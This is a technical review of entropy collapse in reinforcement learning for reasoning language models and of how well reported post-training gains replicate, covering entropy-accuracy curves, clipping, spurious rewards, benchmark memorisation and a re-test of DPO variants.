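Policy entropy is computed from the policy's own next-token probabilities, so it requires no judge or opponent. When researchers train a model on mathematics or programming with reinforcement learning, its entropy usually falls steeply early on and then stays close to zero, which they call entropy collapse. Many researchers treat this as a fault and propose ways to keep entropy up, while others have raised test scores by deliberately lowering it. Whether a given entropy is a good sign therefore depends on how the policy reached it.

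### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Suppose a policy gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so its entropy is 0.50. Only one of the answers is correct and earns a reward of 1. The policy then takes one training step with a learning rate of 1, under the simple rule from Razin and colleagues' analysis. If the common answer is correct, its probability rises to 85% and entropy falls to 0.43. If the rare answer is correct, its probability rises to 26% and entropy rises to 0.57, but entropy starts to fall once that probability passes 50%.

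Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule for a small step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)\,A(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the policy's high-probability responses also tend to have high advantages. This is the usual case, because a pretrained model's high-probability responses are often correct. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance between probability and advantage stayed positive throughout the run and was larger for easier prompts.

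*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a more detailed formula for how training on a single token changes entropy. In GRPO runs on three models, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the actual changes in entropy, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance. The covariance may still explain the overall trend, but it predicts the effect of individual tokens poorly. The newer formula predicts that entropy falls when training rewards a probable token or penalises an improbable one, and rises when training rewards an improbable token or penalises a probable one. Training only on correct answers made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on incorrect ones kept it high.

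Low entropy can stop exploration because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses with identical rewards. If a policy gives the same answer 99.9% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a different answer, so training can rarely correct that answer if it is wrong.

### A curve from entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus (an extra reward for high entropy). On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They found that accuracy on validation problems, $R$, follows

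$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. With the invented values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the curve gives:

| Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0 | 70% |

Cui and colleagues describe training as trading entropy for accuracy. Entropy can't go below zero, so they put the ceiling on accuracy at $b - a$, which is 70% for this policy. A team can calculate this ceiling long before the run ends.

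The curve fitted closely for every model and both subjects, and two numbers were enough to describe more than 200 measurements. This fit is less striking than it sounds because entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off, and many smooth curves can link two such series. The exponential is also nearly a straight line at low entropy. With $a = 0.2$, the curve and the line differ by only 0.7 points of accuracy at an entropy of 0.25.

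The forecasts need similar caution. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 15% of training for the Qwen2.5 models and predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. But the average run had made more than three quarters of its gains by then, so guessing that accuracy would rise a little further might also have worked well.

The coefficients relating entropy to accuracy carried over between three algorithms. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve with GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, which also learns a reward for the steps within a response. This is survival in the strictest sense, because a given entropy corresponded to the same accuracy under all three. However, the test used only one base model, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate advantages.

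The coefficients differed between base models. Within the Qwen2.5 family they changed smoothly with model size and also depended on the training data. If a second model has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, its ceiling is 50%. At an entropy of 0.1 it is further along its own curve than the first model is at 0.3, but it scores 47% and the first model scores 63%. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other models and data.

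### How the algorithm moves entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, compared several algorithms on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to complete tasks. The algorithms in the table differ mainly in how often they reuse a batch of responses and how far probabilities can move before the algorithm stops adjusting them.

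| Algorithm | Use of each batch | Limit on the change in probability | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | One update | None | Falls, but much less than with GRPO |
| GRPO | Several updates | 20% up or down, for each token | Falls by nearly 90% |
| DAPO | Several updates | 28% up, 20% down, for each token | Holds up better, and sometimes grows out of control |
| GSPO | Several updates | 0.04% up, 0.03% down, as an average per token over the whole response | Holds up better than with GRPO |

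The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can't become 20% more probable, so it never reaches the limit. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit in ten consecutive batches ends up at 6% under GRPO and 12% under DAPO. DAPO therefore leaves more room for the updates that raise entropy. GSPO's limit of 0.04% per token compounds over the response, so the probability of a 1,000-token response can rise by 49%. RLOO has no limit, but it also doesn't update repeatedly on the same advantages.

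Rounding in the training software can reverse these tendencies. Training programs often round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near a log-probability of -5, bfloat16 has steps of about 0.03, so the program may compute a true probability ratio of 1.18 as 1.21 and stop the update too early. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the rounding raises the measured ratio on average. The upper limit then takes effect too soon and the lower one too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO is designed to do. When they removed the rounding and trained in a 16-bit format with finer steps, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld grew rapidly instead of collapsing. Some collapses that earlier papers attributed to an algorithm may therefore have come from the number format.

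The base model and the task matter as well. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO, making either eight updates per batch or one. Both runs started with entropy of about 0.25, a quarter of the lowest late-training value in the healthy JustRL run, and fell almost to zero within 50 steps. Using each batch only once did not prevent the collapse, although RLOO, which also uses each batch once, kept much more entropy in the experiments of Petrenko and colleagues. They suggest that a base model whose confidence already matches the rewards will lose entropy under any of these algorithms. That fits a model specialised in mathematics, but the two studies differ in other ways too, such as how they scale advantages.

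### When entropy is held up

Intervening to hold entropy up tests the fitted curve harder than another ordinary run does. Taken literally, the curve implies that a policy held at higher entropy will be less accurate, but if entropy collapse is what stops progress, the intervention should make the final policy more accurate.

Cui and colleagues tried this with KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, at most two in every thousand. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. These policies no longer followed the earlier curve, which Cui and colleagues claim only for runs without such interventions.

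Other ways of keeping entropy up did not help. A small entropy bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between held entropy steady without improving accuracy. A KL penalty also steadied entropy, but accuracy fell. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy an intervention produced and the model's accuracy.

Hao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each compared several interventions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same training set and the same six benchmarks. In the table, Clip-higher is GRPO with DAPO's higher upper limit, and Clip-Cov leaves some high-covariance tokens out of the update. STEER, Hao and colleagues' new method, gives less weight to tokens whose entropy is about to change a lot. OPEFO is Xu and colleagues' new method.

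| Method | Average accuracy, Hao and colleagues | Average accuracy, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | – | 50.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.5% | 47.8% |
| Clip-higher | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| KL-Cov | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 45.7% | 50.7% |
| STEER | 48.6% | – |
| OPEFO | – | 52.4% |

KL-Cov gained 0.2 points over GRPO in Hao and colleagues' study and 5.0 in the other. Hao and colleagues tested seven earlier interventions, including KL-Cov, and their results ranged from 0.2 points below GRPO to 1.5 above it. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, they tested two of the seven, and both scored nearly two points below GRPO. An intervention that works in its own paper may do very little in someone else's set-up, even with the same base model.

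The second row of the table is the best evidence against entropy as a measure of quality. GRPO with one update per batch beat ordinary GRPO by 4.6 points, although entropy collapsed in the same way in both. On Qwen3-4B-Base the gain was 5.3 points, which put it level with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Most of the improvement those interventions made over GRPO was therefore possible without preventing entropy collapse. The comparison is imperfect because Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate to suit the larger updates. They also reported each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which inflates every score in the table.

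OPEFO still added 2.3 points to GRPO with one update per batch. For each batch, it estimates how much the updates will raise and lower entropy, then rescales the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates so that their effects cancel. If the first group's effects add up to 1 and the second's to 3, it multiplies the first group by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. Entropy stayed steady with OPEFO, as it did with STEER in a test that removed almost all limits on updates. Both methods also change which tokens the policy learns from, so steadier entropy may not have caused the gains.

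Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee more exploration. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the entropy bonus made entropy grow out of control after about 400 steps. The resulting policy had higher average accuracy than the one trained with GRPO, but it solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts at each, on all four benchmarks where they measured this. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO.

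*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) explains why an entropy bonus works in robotics and games but not for language models. The bonus pulls the policy towards giving every possible action the same probability, and a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all of them useless at any point. If a policy that is certain of the next token moves 1% of its probability to 100,000 random ones, its entropy rises to 0.17, about the same as a 96/4 split between two sensible tokens, and a 1,000-token response will contain about ten random tokens. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were right but not when five or fewer were. Shen's method, AEnt, measures entropy only over the most probable tokens and adjusts the size of the bonus during training. The paper reports consistent gains over the baselines in mathematics.

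Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. They add up entropy over the run and find that a higher total goes with higher test accuracy, more clearly on AppWorld than in mathematics. Part of this correlation is automatic, because entropy is positive at every step and so the total grows during a run, as accuracy usually does. The comparison between algorithms is more informative, and the methods that kept entropy steady did finish with higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO. But the best AppWorld result came from RLOO with the finer number format, and RLOO has no mechanism for controlling entropy.

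### Raising scores by lowering entropy

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses negative average token entropy as the reward, so training makes the policy more certain without using correct answers. If entropy collapse were harmful in itself, this should make the model worse.

Petrenko and colleagues attribute such results to knowledge already in the base model. If the model's more probable answers are usually correct, making them still more probable raises accuracy. They give the same explanation for why training on a model's own majority vote works and why random rewards have raised scores on one model family.

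The same fall in entropy can raise one base model's accuracy and lower another's. Suppose two models each have two possible answers to every problem, one of them correct, and give the more likely answer 60% of the time. That answer is correct on 70% of problems for model A and 30% for model B. Training then makes both models give their more likely answer every time.

| | Correct in one attempt, before | Correct in one attempt, after | Correct at least once in eight, before | Correct at least once in eight, after |
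|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 70% | 99% | 70% |
| Model B | 46% | 30% | 99% | 30% |

Entropy falls by the same amount in both models, but this helps one and harms the other. Both lose the ability to find the right answer by trying again, which Petrenko and colleagues also describe in real models. The method should therefore work on base models that are already fairly good at the task and fail on those whose confident answers are often wrong. Repeating it on several models from one strong family would not test this, so a useful replication would include a weak model, or a subject in which a strong model's confident answers are often wrong.

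Like generative perplexity, this reward favours repetitive text because it averages over tokens. Confidence also becomes less informative as training goes on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more severely entropy collapses, the less a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A team can notice this from the reward if it trains on correct answers, but not if it rewards confidence alone.

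### A few decisive tokens

In a solution, the earlier tokens nearly determine most of the later ones, such as the second half of a word or the next digit of a number the model is copying. The important choices occur in a few places. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that set the direction of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in passages where the model checks or corrects itself.

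Average entropy can hide what happens at the few tokens that determine how a solution proceeds. Suppose a policy writes a 500-token solution in which 20 decisive tokens have an entropy of 1.0 and the other 480 have an entropy of 0.01, for an average of about 0.05. A second policy with an entropy of 0.1 at the decisive tokens and 0.0475 elsewhere has the same average. The first policy still samples different ways to solve the problem, while the second almost always uses the same one and varies slightly in its wording.

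The results of Cui and colleagues also suggest that a few tokens are important. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance was 5.65 for the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Intervening on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 tokens completely changed the entropy curve.

Entropy at decisive tokens is a better guide than average entropy to where a policy still has choices, but neither has proved a dependable basis for improving the policy. *Reasoning with Exploration* proposes giving high-entropy tokens a larger advantage to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues point out that a larger advantage magnifies any change in entropy, including a fall, and in their runs the method made entropy collapse faster than ordinary GRPO did. It scored 0.9 points above GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 1.9 points below it on Qwen2.5-14B. *Beyond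 the 80/20 Rule* credits high-entropy tokens with most of the benefit of reinforcement learning and restricts training to them. When Hao and colleagues tried this, it gained 0.6 points over GRPO.

### A warning that a run has stalled

Entropy has a firmer link to whether a policy can still learn than to how good it is. Shen proves, for an idealised policy with a separate adjustable number for every token in every context, that

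$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert \le 2H_{\text{total}}$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $\nabla V$ its gradient, and $H_{\text{total}}$ the entropy summed over the response. When entropy reaches zero, so does the gradient, and training stops.

The bound is too loose to detect a stalled run, though. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a response, the gradient in this setting can never exceed 0.5, so the bound adds information only when the total entropy is below 0.25. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that means an average below 0.00025 per token. If a training log shows an average of 0.01, the total is 10, and the theorem can't be used to tell whether the run has stalled. The fraction of groups with identical rewards, which Hugging Face's GRPO code also logs, is a more direct measure of stalling.

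Even a run that has really stalled may have stalled at a good policy or a bad one. A policy that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time has the same entropy as one that gives the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and both have almost no gradient. More generally, Shen's second result shows that a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the policy gives some optimal response a reasonable probability, and entropy does not measure that probability.

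Entropy may be more useful for deciding whether to train a model further on something else. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued on the other. Models first trained with GRPO had little entropy left and did poorly in the second stage. Models first trained with DAPO or an entropy-controlled version of GRPO started the second stage with plenty of entropy and learned more. The result held in both directions, averaged over three random seeds. The first-stage algorithms differ in more than entropy, so the result doesn't prove that entropy was the cause, but a team planning another round of training has good reason to consider entropy as well as accuracy when choosing a checkpoint.

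## How often do the papers' reported gains replicate?

When outside researchers re-test post-training methods under equal conditions, many of the reported gains shrink or vanish. This matters for diagnostics because a paper usually validates its diagnostic on the same runs that show its gain. Suppose a paper proposes a way to keep entropy up and reports that entropy and accuracy both rose. If the rise in accuracy was an artifact of the evaluation, the paper contains no evidence that entropy and accuracy are related.

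Selective publication can make a diagnostic seem to track accuracy when the two are unrelated. A method designed to raise a diagnostic will nearly always raise it, so if researchers publish only when accuracy also rises, both will rise in every published paper.

### Re-evaluating published models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated published reasoning models with the same software and answer checking, and with the best sampling settings for each model. Ten of the models were trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled model, a small model already trained on the written solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the accuracy of five of them and of their shared 1.5-billion-parameter starting model.

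| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% | 52.4% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% | 53.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% | 53.9% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% | 56.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% | 55.5% |

Of the ten models, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with a robust gain across benchmarks. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but none of these replicated. The count of one in ten is slightly harsh, because two of the models were meant mainly to give shorter answers. FastCuRL is also borderline, since its gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is a little over twice the error expected from averaging ten runs per model.

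Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model without such training. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. On AIME 2024 they gained 2.0, 7.3 and 10.0 points, but on AIME 2025 the first two gained 2.0 and 0.1 points and the third lost 0.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the older test. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than any of the three.

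Gains from SFT on the solutions of larger models held up more consistently, including on AIME 2025. The models trained this way had a stronger teacher, so the comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven. The SFT group also includes Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists as a product of reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues compared 18 such models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Much of this came from one programming model, which gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 outside it. If the averages weight all models equally, the other 17 gained about 1.3 points and lost about 2.0. So the gains are real in the subjects the models trained on, but a diagnostic that tracks them may not track broader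 improvement.

### Small tests and what they do to a diagnostic

AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The distilled starting model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across evaluation runs. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of $4.8\sqrt2 \approx 6.8$ points, and two runs of the same model would differ by more than 10 points about one time in seven.

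Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that changing the sampling temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on another computing cluster moved it by up to 8. Two evaluation programs usually agreed to within a point or two, but one model scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Cutting off long answers or leaving out the model's usual prompt format also lowered scores. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

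Noise in the target hides good diagnostics as well as flattering bad ones. If a diagnostic has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true gains of different methods, its expected correlation with the measured gains is roughly

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{noise}}}}$$

where the two $V$s are the variances of the true gains and of the measurement error. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. With single runs on AIME the error is 6.8 points, so even a perfect diagnostic would show a correlation of only 0.28. With ten runs per model the error falls to 2.1 points and the correlation rises to 0.68. A weak correlation in a paper with one run per method therefore says little against the diagnostic.

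### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss, usually testing them on models and data they chose themselves. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared them in about 240 training runs that shared one codebase. The runs used Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the main test was GSM8K.

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained plain DPO and 19 alternatives with five seeds each. If no alternative differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one comparison reached the usual 5% significance level. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0026.

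None of the 19 alternatives beat plain DPO by this standard. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013), which would have counted as significant in a paper that tested ORPO alone. SimPO was the only alternative that differed significantly from DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

The null result is weaker evidence than it appears, because with five runs each and a typical spread of about two points, the corrected test would usually miss a true difference of four points. Li states that the design could reliably detect differences of one point, which is inconsistent with a spread that large. The study does show that no alternative has a large advantage over DPO in this set-up.

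Training loss would have predicted these results poorly. The loss of one alternative, SPPO, rose to 84, while DPO's loss starts at 0.69. But the SPPO models averaged 52.6%, almost three points more than plain DPO.

Li also compared methods across model sizes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when only answers in the required format count.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
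| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller model sizes but the best at 7 billion parameters, so a team that chose its method by testing small models would have discarded it.

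But the reversal depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Li also used a flexible rule that accepts answers in other formats. Under that rule, the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model drops to 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0% and KTO at 82.5% and barely ahead of SFT at 80.3%. At 3 billion parameters, SFT, DPO and SimPO all improve on the starting model under the strict rule but lower its score under the flexible one, from 62.9% to between 40% and 45%. A diagnostic validated against the strict score could therefore fail against the flexible one, even on the same models and responses.

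SimPO's settings may also have held it back. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5, so a pair reaches the target only when

$$0.1\,(\bar\ell_c - \bar\ell_r) \ge 0.5$$

where $\bar\ell_c$ and $\bar\ell_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. The difference has to reach 5, which would make each token of the preferred response about 150 times as probable, on average, as a token of the rejected one. Few pairs can ever get there.

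The study is also limited to one model family, and its second mathematics test, MATH, hardly separated the methods. Five methods that spanned 19 points on GSM8K finished within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, less than the sampling error of a single score. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li could not check whether the same was true at 7 billion.

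Li found that the program never passed the random seed to the code that orders the training data, so runs with supposedly different seeds were identical. Li fixed the bug and reran five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. Their ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the comparison of 20 versions, twelve had exactly the same final training loss across all five seeds, as the bug would produce, yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for every version. Identical models should give identical answers here, so the p-values are somewhat suspect.

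Earlier re-tests in other fields also found that reported gains often shrank or disappeared. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, on four datasets. With equal tuning, none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-tested more than a dozen loss functions that teach a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of changes to the transformer and found that most did not help. Most of those that did were either minor changes or had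 been developed in the codebase used for the test.

### Rewards without information

A control can reveal more than another replication. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the true reward with worse and worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
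| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

In the coin-flip run, the average reward stays near 0.5 throughout while accuracy rises by 21 points. That run's reward curve is useless as a diagnostic, and the accuracy gain is no evidence that the reward was good.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight models besides the two Qwen2.5-Math ones. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general Qwen2.5 models. On Llama and OLMo2 models, random and wrong rewards nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it. Two methods from other papers, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single example, also worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on the others.

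Part of the explanation is a habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no means of running it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have brought the model to

$$0.956\times 60.9\% + 0.044\times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

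which accounts for about half of the 21-point gain. Simply making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised it to 64.4%. The same sentence cost the general Qwen2.5-7B 19 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 22.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards can strengthen a habit. A coin-flip reward raises each response's probability as often as it lowers it, so the effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's upper limit on changes in probability, which restrains rare tokens more than common ones and so favours habits. When they removed the limit, accuracy rose or fell depending on the random seed.

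*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that this bias is too small to teach the model anything, and reports gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less harm.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute such gains to memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from a test published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems. Random rewards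 made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Given 60% of the text, the Qwen model could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, so gains in the re-evaluations that were confined to AIME 2024 may partly be recall.

Memorised questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used synthetic problems and still found such gains on OLMo-2, whose final version had shown none in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. The gains depended on which of two checkpoints was trained, one from the end of pretraining or one from slightly later, after a little training on more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint was trained 16 times on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later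 one gained 13.7.

The runs behind those averages varied widely. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, but one of its 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 must have averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. A paper based on a single run would most likely have reported little or no gain, but it could have reported a gain of 66.5 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the dispute open because the studies differ in prompts, limits and models. Under any of the three explanations, it makes sense to include a run with random rewards and use more than one model family when validating a diagnostic.

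In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did include such a run. They trained Qwen3-4B on generated logic puzzles and tested it on eight mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | New logic puzzles | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for correct format | 37.4% | 49.4% |
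| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| SFT on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Only the correct reward improved benchmark scores, so training alone does not explain the 6.3-point gain. This result doesn't contradict the gains on Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen3-4B had already been through extensive post-training, and Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning gained little from almost any reward.

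In the last row, the diagnostic clearly failed. Accuracy on new puzzles is the obvious number to watch in such a run, and it ranks SFT above reinforcement learning, but the SFT model lost half of its starting score on the benchmarks. Puzzle accuracy indicated the right direction within reinforcement learning but became misleading when the training algorithm changed.

### Where the gain starts

A gain also depends on the untrained model's score, which authors have little incentive to maximise. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on rewarding a model's own confidence. Most reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or independent evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. The check isn't independent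 of the earlier re-evaluation, since Prabhu worked on both and the check uses scores from the re-evaluation.

The gains reported in *Spurious Rewards* depend heavily on the model's starting score. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. From the higher figure, the coin-flip reward gains 6.5 points and the correct reward 14.2, so random rewards no longer nearly match correct ones but produce less than half their gain. This correction is rough because the trained models might also score higher under the other evaluation. Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain only brought the model up to the level it reached without its chat template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

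The three papers on confidence rewards matter most for diagnostics because their case for low entropy relies on accuracy having risen along with confidence. If training mainly taught the model to put its answer in the expected place, accuracy would rise and entropy would fall without either causing the other.

Chandak and colleagues audited gains, and neither their audit nor the other re-evaluations described here included a count of how many papers test a diagnostic under a second algorithm, base model or judge. Such a count could be made by reading the papers, with little computation, but it would need a rule for what qualifies as a second method. A loose rule would accept two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the experiments with random rewards show why a stricter one should require a second model family.
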